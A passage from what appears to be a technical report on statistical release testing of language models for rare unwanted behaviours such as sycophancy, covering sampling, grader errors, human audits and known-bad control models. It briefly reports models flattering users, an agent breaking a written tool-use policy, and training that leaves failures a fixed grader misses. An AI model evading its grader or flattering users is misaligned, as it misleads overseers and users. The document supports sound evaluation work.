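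Since the incumbent's rate can't be below zero, this upper bound on the candidate's rate also limits the regression. A candidate with no failures in 3,000 cases is non-inferior with a margin of 0.1 points at α = 5%, whatever the incumbent's rate. However, a candidate with a true rate of 0.1% would pass this test only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 28,000, so this shortcut is useful only for behaviors that are almost absent.

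For a relative margin, the developer can compare the two models' failure counts. Suppose the models answer equal numbers of separate prompts and the candidate's failure rate is 1.25 times the incumbent's, the limit under a 25% margin. Each failure then has a 1.25/2.25 = 55.6% chance of coming from the candidate. With 20 failures in total, the candidate passes only if it produced six or fewer. A candidate at the margin would pass 1.9% of the time, and one as good as the incumbent would pass only 6% of the time, which is why the developer needs hundreds of failures.

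Some methods work for any scores within a known range without relying on the normal approximation, but they need more data. Zhang and colleagues' sample-size formula for one such method requires about 236,000 prompts in the example where the paired test needs 4,200, because the formula does not account for how often the models agree. Exact tests designed for yes-or-no outcomes need much less data than these methods.

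### Harder prompts

The simplest way to observe more failures is to use prompts that provoke them. If a behavior appears in 0.1% of responses in ordinary use but 20% of responses to difficult prompts, testing against a 25% relative margin requires about 1,350 cases per model on the difficult prompts instead of 336,000 on ordinary ones. But applying the result to ordinary use assumes that the ratio between the models' failure rates is the same there, which testing on difficult prompts alone can't show.

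The way the developer finds difficult prompts can bias the comparison. Suppose the incumbent always fails on 100 of 100,000 prompts, while the candidate always fails on 50 of those and on 150 others. The candidate's overall failure rate is twice as high. But on a test set of the incumbent's known failures, the candidate fails half as often as the incumbent, because the set omits the 150 prompts on which only the candidate fails. A fairer set would include prompts that cause either model to fail, or prompts from people who had seen neither model's answers.

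Algorithms that choose which cases to grade can also bias the results. Zhu, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators*, studied active testing, which selects the most informative cases to label. For one text classifier, its estimates became more consistent as the number of labels grew, but they were systematically too high from 60 labels onwards. In a release test, such a bias could produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong difference between the old and new models.

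### Importance sampling

A developer can also keep the prompts unchanged and make failures more likely in the responses. Testing only one response per request can miss many failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. With one greedy response per request, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

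To avoid drawing 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample responses from that version, and give each harmful response the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

A harmful response that the unsafe version is 100 times as likely to produce as the original model counts as one hundredth of a failure. Harmless responses count as zero, and the average across all responses estimates the original model's failure rate. In their experiments, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used it for sycophancy and hallucination.

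The unsafe version has to be able to produce every failure that the original can, but even then it may produce some of them too rarely. For example, a model might fail in two ways, each in 1 of 10,000 responses, while its unsafe version produces the first kind of failure in 10% of responses and the second still in 1 of 10,000. The estimate is right on average, but in about 90% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In most of the other tests, the second kind appears once with a weight of 1, and the estimate is more than five times too high.

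In a comparison, each model needs its own unsafe version. If the incumbent's version finds its failures more reliably than the candidate's does, the candidate will look safer than it is. A developer can check the estimates from both versions against ordinary sampling on a few prompts where failures are common enough to count. Importance sampling does not reduce the variation between prompts. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so a test still needs many prompts.

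Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and do not use an unsafe version. They periodically shift the sampling budget toward unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in a failure, so the method's efficiency depends on recognizing those responses early.

### Extrapolating from more common events

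Extrapolation uses measurable behavior to predict behavior too rare to measure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful response. They fit a line through the ten highest values, on a transformed scale, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. The method assumes that the largest probabilities follow a particular statistical pattern and that test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones.

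One study used 900 prompts to forecast misuse risk for 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to warn a developer about a danger that a small test missed, but not to tell whether a candidate is within a 25% margin. Each forecast also depends on only ten prompts, so two equally risky models could easily get different forecasts.

A developer might instead count mild failures and assume that severe ones change in proportion. But in the earlier example with four severity scores, the candidate had fewer failures overall and eight times as many of the worst kind. Before relying on mild failures, the developer should check that the two rates moved together in several past updates.

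### Stopping a test early

A developer can look at the results before running every case, but looking more often requires a stricter rule for passing. With five equally spaced looks and a multiplier of 1.96 at each, a candidate exactly at the margin has about a 7% chance of passing at some point, instead of 2.5% with a single look. Extending a failed test counts as another look. If a developer runs 5,000 cases, fails the candidate, runs 5,000 more and tests all 10,000 in the usual way, the false-pass rate rises to about 4%.

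*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from clinical trials called group sequential testing. The paper uses Pocock's rule, which applies the same stricter multiplier at every look (2.41 for five looks). In the example that needed 10,000 cases per model, the maximum rises to about 12,000, but an equally good candidate has a one-in-five chance of passing at the first look, after 2,400. The method requires independent cases, an approximately normal test statistic and a number of looks that the developer fixes in advance. The developer can abandon an unpromising candidate at any time, since this can't cause a false pass.

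Arviv and colleagues report an 80% reduction in cost on a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, achieved by stopping each model's evaluation once the interval for its score had narrowed to ±2.5 points. The saving came from accepting less precision, and intervals that wide would be of little use with a one-point margin.

E-values allow a developer to check the results after every test case. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative quantity that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, an e-value has at most a 1 in 40 chance of reaching 40, so rejecting the hypothesis at 40 limits false passes to at most 2.5%. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains how to extend this guarantee to data that keep arriving.

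For a paired non-inferiority test, one can think of this as a series of bets against the claim that the candidate is worse by the margin or more. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

1 + λ(Δ − dᵢ),

where dᵢ is 1 if only the candidate fails, −1 if only the incumbent fails and 0 if they agree. λ sets the size of the bet, and the developer has to choose it before seeing the next result. If the true regression is at or beyond the margin, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) bets on paired differences in a similar way to test whether a candidate improves on an incumbent.

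With a one-point margin, 4% discordant pairs and λ = 0.25, an equally good candidate needs about 3,000 prompts on average to pass, compared with 4,200 for the fixed test. But only about 79% of such candidates pass within 4,200 prompts, compared with 90% in the fixed test, and some need many more.

Sequential tests need independent cases too. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how vision-language models read price charts, handles related cases by betting once on each independent block. If the prompts come from templates, the developer would place one bet per template, based on the average difference across that template's prompts.

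## How do grader errors let a worse model pass?

The sample sizes above hold only if the grader is always right. Real graders miss some unwanted responses and flag some harmless ones, and these mistakes tend to make two models look more alike than they are. A developer who ignores them can pass a candidate that is worse by the full margin, and collecting more responses makes this more likely.

### How errors shrink the difference

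A grader's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If a model shows the behavior at a true rate p, the grader flags a share of its responses equal to

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The first term is the true cases that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Rearranged, this is

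observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × p,

where J, the Youden index, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth has a J of 0. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the false-alarm term cancels when the developer subtracts one rate from the other, which leaves

observed d = J × true d.

Suppose the incumbent's true rate is 5%, the candidate's is 7% and the margin is two points. The candidate is exactly at the margin, so it should pass only 2.5% of the time. If the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.75. The grader flags 5 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.75% of the incumbent's responses and 5 + 0.75 × 7 = 10.25% of the candidate's, so the observed difference is 1.5 points.

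With 10,000 separate cases per model, the standard error is 0.41 points, and the candidate passes if the observed difference is below 2 − 1.96 × 0.41 = 1.19 points. The observed difference averages 1.5 points, so the candidate passes about 23% of the time.

| Cases per model | Standard error (points) | Candidate passes if observed d is below | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 9% |
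| 10,000 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 23% |
| 40,000 | 0.21 | 1.59 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 99.8% |

More data raises the false-pass rate because it reduces the random error but not the bias. A larger test estimates the biased difference of 1.5 points more precisely, and that difference is inside the margin. The developer is in effect using a margin of Δ/J, or 2.67 points. Pairing the models' answers also raises the false-pass rate because it shrinks the standard error.

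The same bias is much less harmful in a superiority test. If the two models are truly equal, multiplying their difference by J still gives zero, so the grader's errors cause no extra false alarms. They only make real differences harder to find. With 2,500 cases per model, a test for a significant regression would detect the two-point difference 85% of the time with a perfect grader and 44% of the time with this one. The European Medicines Agency draws the same contrast for drug trials and warns that even unsystematic deficiencies can bias a trial toward non-inferiority.

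### False alarms and relative margins

A relative margin is far more vulnerable to false alarms than an absolute one. In *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes*, Grint, White and colleagues (2026) simulated trials comparing a new tuberculosis vaccine with the existing one. The outcome was infection, which blood tests detect imperfectly. The new vaccine's true infection risk was set exactly at the margin, 1.25 times that of the existing one, so it should have passed in 2.5% of trials. They ran 2,000 trials for each combination of risk and test accuracy, with enough participants to give an equally good vaccine an 80% chance of passing if the blood test were perfect.

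The table shows their results for a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The last column is a calculation for trials of the same size with the same margin stated as a difference.

| True risk with existing vaccine | Observed risks | Observed ratio | False passes, ratio margin | False passes, difference margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% and 7.3% | 1.07 | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 9.5% and 10.6% | 1.12 | 53.2% | 4.2% |
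| 8% | 12.2% and 14.0% | 1.15 | 27.8% | 4.4% |

If the true risk with the existing vaccine is 2%, the blood test flags 19 real infections and 49 false ones per 1,000 people who had it, and about 24 real and 49 false per 1,000 who had the new vaccine. Subtracting one group's total from the other's removes almost all the false positives, but in a ratio they stay in both the numerator and the denominator and pull it toward 1.

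False alarms still reduce the power of a difference test because they add noise. In the 2% scenario, the chance that an equally good vaccine passes with a difference margin falls from about 89% to 43%. But the resulting mistake is to fail a good vaccine rather than pass a bad one.

Low sensitivity, by contrast, removes the same share of true cases from both groups, which shrinks the difference between their rates but leaves the ratio unchanged. Grint and colleagues found false-pass rates of 2.1% to 2.6% with 95% sensitivity and perfect specificity. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) gives an example from a trial of sildenafil (Viagra), in which a questionnaire with 97% sensitivity and 88% specificity classified men as having normal erectile function or not. Correcting for the questionnaire's errors raised the difference between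 drug and placebo from 34 to 41 percentage points and raised the ratio much more, from 3.5 to 18.8.

Relative margins are most attractive for rare behaviors, where a grader's false alarms can easily outnumber true cases. Suppose the incumbent shows a behavior in 0.1% of responses and the candidate in 0.2%. A grader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.09% of the incumbent's responses and 1.19% of the candidate's. The candidate's true rate is twice the incumbent's, but its flagged rate is only 9% higher, well within a 25% margin. Repeated grading adds to the problem, as Grint and colleagues note for repeated blood tests. If a grader with 99% specificity checks each of five replies separately, it will flag about 5% of harmless conversations.

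One remedy is to have people check every flagged response and discard the false alarms. If they judge correctly, specificity is 100%, and the ratio is unbiased as long as the grader's sensitivity is the same for both models. In the test of a 0.1% behavior that needed 336,000 cases per model, they would have to read about 3,700 flagged responses from the incumbent instead of all 336,000.

### When the grader treats the two models differently

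So far the grader's error rates have been the same for both models. If they differ, which statisticians call differential error, the bias can go either way:

observed d = J × true d + (change in sensitivity × candidate's rate) + (change in false-alarm rate × (1 − candidate's rate)).

Here, J is the grader's index for the incumbent, the changes are measured from incumbent to candidate, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. The true rates in the next table are again 5% and 7%, and the grader has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity for the incumbent.

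| Grader's accuracy for the candidate | Observed candidate rate | Observed d (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for the incumbent | 10.25% | +1.5 |
| Sensitivity 60% | 8.85% | +0.1 |
| Specificity 97% | 8.39% | −0.4 |
| Specificity 93% | 12.11% | +3.4 |

The second row could describe a candidate whose flattery is subtler, so the grader misses more of it. A small change in specificity matters more, because it applies to the 93% of responses that are harmless. If specificity rises by only two points, the worse candidate looks better than the incumbent.

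Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured the size of these effects for successive versions of AI agents. The main experiment used 35 public configurations of one coding agent, which had each tried to fix the same 250 software problems. Three language models graded the proposed fixes without seeing the results of the software tests, which served as the reference. A fourth grader became unavailable partway through. Li had chosen 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, giving 60 comparisons across the three graders.

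The graders wrongly accepted 40% to 66% of the median agent's failed fixes, depending on the grader. One grader's rate ranged from 7.5% to 95% across agents. On the same problems, the graders accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of a second coding agent. A plausible explanation is that stronger agents' mistakes look more like working code, though the study can't establish the cause.

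Differential error was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons. With a simulated grader that had equal error rates for all agents, it would have been detectable in about 1%. On average, the newer version's score relative to the older one was 2.8 points higher with the graders than on the tests. In one pair, the newer version scored 0.4 points lower than the older one on the tests, with an interval from 5.2 points lower to 4.4 higher. With two of the graders, it scored 8.0 and 9.6 points higher. With a five-point margin, it would narrowly fail on the test results but pass easily on either grader's verdicts.

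Grader errors affected conventional release decisions less than these figures suggest. The verdict ("better", "worse" or "inconclusive") differed between graders and tests in 11 of the 60 comparisons, fewer than the simulated grader with equal error rates would have produced. Most of the newer versions were better, so the graders' bias toward them partly offset the attenuation. If a candidate is worse, a bias in its favor would add to the attenuation.

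Li also reports a confident reversal on simulated customer-service tasks in a shop. The official score put GPT-4o 9.0 points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as the grader, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The written policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule an average of 7.4 times per successful conversation, and GPT-4o broke it 0.5 times. The official score ignored the rule, while GPT-6 Sol cited it in almost a third of its reasons for rejecting Claude's successes. The grader was measuring a somewhat different behavior from the official score, and the difference penalized Claude's habits. A sycophancy grader that also penalizes warmth would make the same kind of mistake with a warmer candidate.

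All of these were agent tasks, mostly coding, and none measured tone or sycophancy. Coding also has tests to check graders against, which those behaviors lack, though the tests are imperfect. A separate model that saw the official solutions disputed the test result for 23% of the fixes that had failed the tests but that most graders had accepted. The size of the grader errors in Li is therefore weak evidence of how far off a sycophancy grader would be.

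There is still reason to expect differential error in tests of tone and sycophancy, particularly if the developer used the same grader during training. xAI, for example, has used a language model to judge sycophancy while training Grok. Training against a fixed grader rewards a model only for avoiding flattery that the grader detects, so the candidate's remaining failures may be mostly ones the grader misses. Human graders can have a similar problem. Li cites research by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made human evaluators more likely to accept the trained model's wrong answers.

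### Changing the grader between releases

A developer may also replace the grader between releases. If the old grader scored the incumbent and the new one scores the candidate, any difference between the graders becomes part of the measured difference between the models.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of successive open models as graders of the same research proposals. The newer models were not consistently stricter, contrary to a common assumption. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on specially constructed examples, but not clearly so on ordinary proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments about each one and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones.

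Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, which need different responses:

- If every score moves by about the same amount, the developer can recalibrate the scale.
- If the order of the responses changes, no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order, so the developer has to score everything again.
- If the grader stops distinguishing between responses, the developer should not use it for this purpose.

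They suggest checking for the third problem, then the second, then the first, using about 200 grader calls on a fixed set of examples. They set the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the rule gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

For a release test, the simplest precaution is to rescore both models' responses with one version of the grader. This removes the difference between graders but doesn't help if the new grader can no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. As J approaches zero, the observed difference between the models does too, and a large enough test will pass almost any candidate. Including a model known to be worse, as a positive control, would expose this failure.

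A fixed set of labeled examples also can't reveal grader errors that occur only on the candidate's responses. Li points out that the examples stay the same when the candidate changes, so they show whether the grader has changed but not whether it is accurate on the new responses.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the error rates are equal for both models, the developer can shrink the margin by the same factor as the difference. The candidate passes if

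observed d + z × standard error < J × Δ.

In the example, reducing the margin from 2 to 1.5 points returns the false-pass rate to 2.5%. The test then needs about 7,500 cases per model to have a 90% chance of passing a candidate whose true rate is also 5%, compared with 2,500 with a perfect grader. The extra cases need only automatic grades, so they are fairly cheap.

The developer also needs human labels to estimate J. Suppose the grader agrees with human labels on 80 of 100 true cases and 95 of 100 non-cases. The 95% interval for J runs from 0.66 to 0.84, so a cautious developer would use 0.66 and a margin of 1.3 points. Finding 100 true cases of a behavior that occurs in 5% of responses requires labeling about 2,000 randomly chosen responses. Labeling only the flagged responses isn't enough, because sensitivity also depends on the cases the grader missed.

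The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 for screening tests, adjusts the rates instead of the margin:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J.

The correction turns the 8.75% and 10.25% in the example back into 5% and 7%. When J is the same for both models, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by J. So if the developer knows J, comparing the corrected difference with the original margin gives the same verdict as comparing the observed difference with the shrunken margin.

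Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add the uncertainty that comes from estimating the error rates. For a single model, the variance of the corrected rate is

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²,

where q is the observed rate on n responses, p is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labeled cases and non-cases. More automatic grades reduce only the first term. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity flags 30% of responses. Even with unlimited automatic grades, it takes about 200 labels to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points.

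The correction can also give impossible answers. In a second analysis of the sildenafil trial, Cappelleri and Chambers used a less accurate cut-off, and the corrected number of men who had not responded to the drug was −4.5.

The method's main weakness in a release test is that the labels usually come from the incumbent, since the candidate is new. If the grader's error rates have changed, the error in the corrected difference is

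differential error / J,

where the differential error is the sum of the last two terms in the earlier formula, and J again belongs to the incumbent. The correction removes the attenuation but magnifies everything else. In the example where specificity rises to 97%, the differential error is −1.86 points and the correction increases it to −2.5. With a J of 0.3, it would be −6.2.

The graders in Li's coding experiment had median J values of only 0.19 to 0.38 for the compared versions. Correcting for grader errors by applying the old version's error rates to the new one raised the average absolute error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and made it worse in 59 of 60 cases. Some increase would occur even with equal error rates, because the correction also magnifies sampling noise. But the error grew more than fivefold in the experiment, compared with about 1.5 to 1.7 times for simulated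 graders with equal error rates. The fourth grader's error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the cases it completed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points. The intervals for both estimates excluded zero.

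Developers can check whether the grader's error rates differ between the models, and Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J with its confidence interval. But an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that the error rates are the same. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, the intervals included zero, yet the corrected results still showed a significant gap between two models of nearly equal accuracy. In the running example, a rise in specificity from 95% to 97% would hide the whole regression, and detecting a change that small 90% of the time requires about 2,000 labeled non-cases from each model.

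The alternative is to estimate the error rates separately for each model. For the two-point margin, this takes more than 4,000 labeled non-cases per model, even with unlimited automatic grades, because errors in the two specificity estimates no longer cancel. People could measure the behavior rates directly with fewer labels.

### Auditing both models' current responses

In a paired human audit, people grade both models' responses to the same randomly chosen prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. The developer applies the ordinary paired test to their verdicts. If the models disagree on 4% of prompts, as in the earlier example, a two-point margin requires about 1,050 prompts, or 2,100 labels. The audit doesn't use the automatic grader, so it requires no assumptions about it.

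Prediction-powered inference tries to reduce the number of labels by combining the audit with automatic grades for a much larger set of prompts:

estimated d = human d on the audited prompts + λ × (grader's d on all prompts − grader's d on the audited prompts).

Suppose people find a difference of +1.2 points on the audited prompts, and the grader finds +0.9 on those prompts and +1.5 on all prompts. The grader's scores suggest that the audited prompts understate the difference by 0.6 points. With λ = 0.5, the estimate rises to 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 points. A version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human audit.

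Because the audited prompts are a random sample, the grader's bias in the two bracketed terms cancels on average, even if the bias differs between the two models. Prediction-powered inference therefore doesn't assume equal error rates, but it requires new labels for every candidate.

Using a grader often saves few human labels. When the pool of prompts is large, the number of labels needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the grader's and the humans' differences on each prompt. Two versions of a model mostly succeed and fail on the same prompts, so the grader has to be right about the few where their results differ. The median ρ was 0.21 in Li's coding experiment and 0.46 for web-browsing agents, which saves about 5% and 21% of labels. With 80 audited coding tasks, PPI++ narrowed the confidence interval from 14.9 to 14.2 points, while fixing λ at 1 widened it to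 19.8.

The table compares the remedies for a margin of two points, a 5% behavior rate and the grader from the running example.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the margin by J | Equal error rates for both models | About 2,000, reusable while the assumption holds |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | Equal error rates for both models | About 2,000, reusable while the assumption holds |
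| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | Labels represent each model's current responses | More than 8,000 |
| Paired human audit | Random prompts, accurate human labels | About 2,100 |
| PPI++ | Random prompts, accurate human labels | About 1,700 to 2,000 |

The first two remedies reduce labeling only if the developer reuses the labels over several releases, but the assumption of equal error rates is least safe in that case. For an important behavior, the paired audit is the better choice, and PPI++ can modestly reduce the number of labels it needs. Automatic grades are still useful for deciding which behaviors to audit.

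An audit needs more than the 40 tasks Li proposes as a rough minimum for reliable PPI++ intervals, because the agents in that study failed often. With a 5% behavior rate, 40 prompts would produce about two unwanted responses from each model. PPI++ can also be inaccurate when the grader is very poor. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly ranked Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true value.

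Human labels contain errors too. In the web-browsing data, two experts agreed on 89% of the attempts they both labeled. If their errors were independent and equally common, each was wrong about 6% of the time, which gives a J of about 0.89. A careful developer would shrink the margin for the human audit as well, from 2 points to about 1.8.

Automatic graders' mistakes overlap, so adding more graders is a poor substitute for human labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a small decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. When language models graded the same items, 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's error, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

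## Would the test have caught a worse model?

Two models will look alike if the grader misses most failures or the prompts are too easy to provoke any, so a worse candidate may pass the test. Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity, and they expect investigators to provide evidence of it.

### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

When a trial finds that one drug works better than another, the result also shows that the trial could detect a difference. A finding of non-inferiority provides no such evidence, because two drugs also look similar if neither worked. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which reproduces international guidance, warns that this is a real possibility for conditions such as depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies. Well-run trials of effective drugs for these conditions often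 fail to show a benefit over placebo, and in such a trial a useless pill could match the standard drug.

Like grader error, a lack of assay sensitivity makes a false pass more likely in a non-inferiority trial but does not make a false claim of superiority more likely. The European Medicines Agency calls this difference crucial. According to the FDA guidance, investigators who hope to show non-inferiority have weaker reasons to prevent errors that could hide a difference than those who hope to find one. They do still benefit from reducing random noise, because noise widens the confidence interval. Likewise, a developer who wants a candidate model to pass benefits from running more prompts but not from making the prompts better at exposing differences between models.

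The most direct evidence of assay sensitivity comes from a three-arm trial, in which some patients receive the new drug, some the standard drug and some a placebo. If the standard drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an ineffective treatment. The European Medicines Agency considers this design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, a systematic review, found few trials that used it.

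The third arm can also be a treatment clearly worse than the standard one. *Dose reduction and withdrawal strategy for TNF-inhibitors in psoriatic arthritis* describes a trial of giving patients less of a drug once their disease is under control. The investigators considered adding a group of patients who would not get the drug back when their symptoms flared up, but decided against it, partly because earlier trials had shown that the outcome measures could distinguish the drug from a placebo.

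Without a third arm, investigators must rely on such earlier trials and on the constancy assumption, which is that the standard drug works as well now as it did then. The European Medicines Agency expects them to check whether the standard drug's results, the patients, the protocol deviations and the missing data resemble those of the earlier trials. In a 2026 conference talk, Phillips called it "highly implausible" that a new trial would resemble the earlier ones in all respects.

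### Adding a known-bad model

The FDA guidance also covers a situation closer to a model update. A trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the trial would have detected the side effect.

A developer can do the same with a positive control, a model known to show more of the unwanted behavior than the incumbent. The incumbent, the candidate and the control answer the same prompts, and one grader scores the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The developer accepts the candidate's pass only if the control fails. If both pass, the result is uninformative, and the developer has to repair the test.

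Running a bad model as a control is easier than running the equivalent control in medicine, because no user has to talk to the model. The developer should run the control again for each release, because reusing an old validation means assuming that changes to the grader, the prompts or the models haven't made the test less sensitive.

The control should count as failing only if the test shows that it is worse than the incumbent by more than the margin, which means that the lower confidence bound on its regression is above Δ. Not showing that the control is non-inferior isn't enough, because a small, noisy test would give that result for almost any model. Similarly, *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials* (Scharpenberg and Brannath, 2023) treats the standard drug as strong only if it beats the placebo by more than the margin,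 because non-inferiority to a drug that failed in the trial is easy to show and worthless.

### How bad should the control be?

Heart-safety studies provide a precedent. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram, and regulators become concerned when it lengthens by about 5 milliseconds. To show that their study could detect an effect that small, investigators include a control drug known to lengthen the interval. EMA's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* allows a control whose effect is demonstrably above 5 milliseconds, or one whose estimated effect is close to 5 and demonstrably above zero. If the control's effect is too large, regulators may doubt that the study could detect 5 milliseconds, and investigators can then look at times when the effect was weaker.

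The same problem arises with language models. Suppose the incumbent flatters users in 10% of cases, the margin is four percentage points, and the developer runs 1,200 cases per model. The table gives a new model's probability of failing three versions of the non-inferiority test. The first version picks up the whole of any regression, the second half of it, and the third a fifth. All three measure the incumbent's rate as 10%.

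| True regression (points) | Whole regression registers | Half registers | One fifth registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 65% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 (the margin) | 97.5% | 65% | 27% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 97.5% | 53% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.5% |

Each column is a detection curve, which shows how the chance that a test fails a model rises with the model's true regression. A control that is 20 points worse fails each of the three tests at least 97.5% of the time. But the third test would pass a candidate whose true regression equals the margin 73% of the time.

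Let s be the share of a true regression that the test registers, and D the control's true regression. The test shows the control to be worse than the margin if s × D is demonstrably above Δ, so this result establishes that

s > Δ / D.

Suppose the margin is four points and a control model known to be 20 points worse shows a measured drop larger than that margin. This shows only that the test measured more than a fifth of the true drop. The same result with a control that is eight points worse would show that it measured more than half, and with one that is five points worse, more than four fifths.

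Controls closer to the margin need more data. To have a 90% chance of showing that the control is worse than the margin, a fully sensitive test needs about 1,600 cases per model for the eight-point control and about 23,000 for the five-point control. A control twice as bad as the margin, such as the eight-point one, is therefore a reasonable minimum standard. If the test measures only half of a regression, a candidate at the margin would pass 35% of the time without a control, but at most 2.5% of the time if the eight-point control is also required to fail.

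Requiring the control to fail also blocks some good candidates. With 1,200 cases per model and a fully sensitive test, an equally good candidate passes 90% of the time. The chance that the candidate passes and the control also fails is only about 72%. With 1,600 cases per model, that chance rises to at least 87%.

A control with a larger regression can be more informative if the developer knows the regression's true size. The test should then recover most of that regression, not just show that it exceeds the margin. For example, if the true regression is 20 points and the measured regression is demonstrably above 16, then s is above 0.8. Showing this takes only about 2,000 cases per model. But the result applies to small regressions only if the test registers the same share of them as of large ones. The EMA similarly requires that the control's measured effect in QT studies resemble its usual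 effect.

Developers can check that assumption with graded controls, for example models that are 0, 2, 4, 8 and 20 points worse than the incumbent. The zero-point control is a second run of the incumbent. Plotting the observed regressions against the true ones shows whether the test misses small differences. To estimate the detection curve, developers can resample the prompts many times, apply the release rule each time, and count how often each control fails. If the prompts come from templates, developers should resample whole templates.

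### Where to find a bad model

| Control | Main advantage | How it may differ from a natural regression |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn version | Its fault arose by accident and affected real users | The next fault may be different, and the developer may have designed the test around this one |
| Earlier checkpoint | The developer may already have it | It may be worse in many unrelated ways, or better on this behavior |
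| Model prompted to misbehave | It is cheap and needs no training | It may misbehave more openly and consistently |
| Model fine-tuned to misbehave | It misbehaves without being told to | The training can have side effects |
| Mixture of good and bad responses | The developer chooses the size of the regression | The bad responses are more frequent but no subtler |

For sycophancy, the obvious control is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, but OpenAI's account does not report how that version scores on the sycophancy tests the company promised to add. ELEPHANT's original results don't show whether it would have caught that version either, because one of its creators told VentureBeat that they had tested a version of GPT-4o from late 2024, before the sycophantic update.

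An earlier checkpoint isn't necessarily worse than the finished model. Of those that Yang and colleagues tested, SmolLM3's would be a useful control for giving way under pushback but not for matching users' opinions. OLMo's was less sycophantic than the finished model, so it would not work as a control for any of the three kinds of sycophancy.

The reasoning can also be circular. If the developer knows that a control is bad only because it did badly on this same test, its failure doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. Independent evidence that the control is bad could come from user complaints or from people who grade a sample of its responses.

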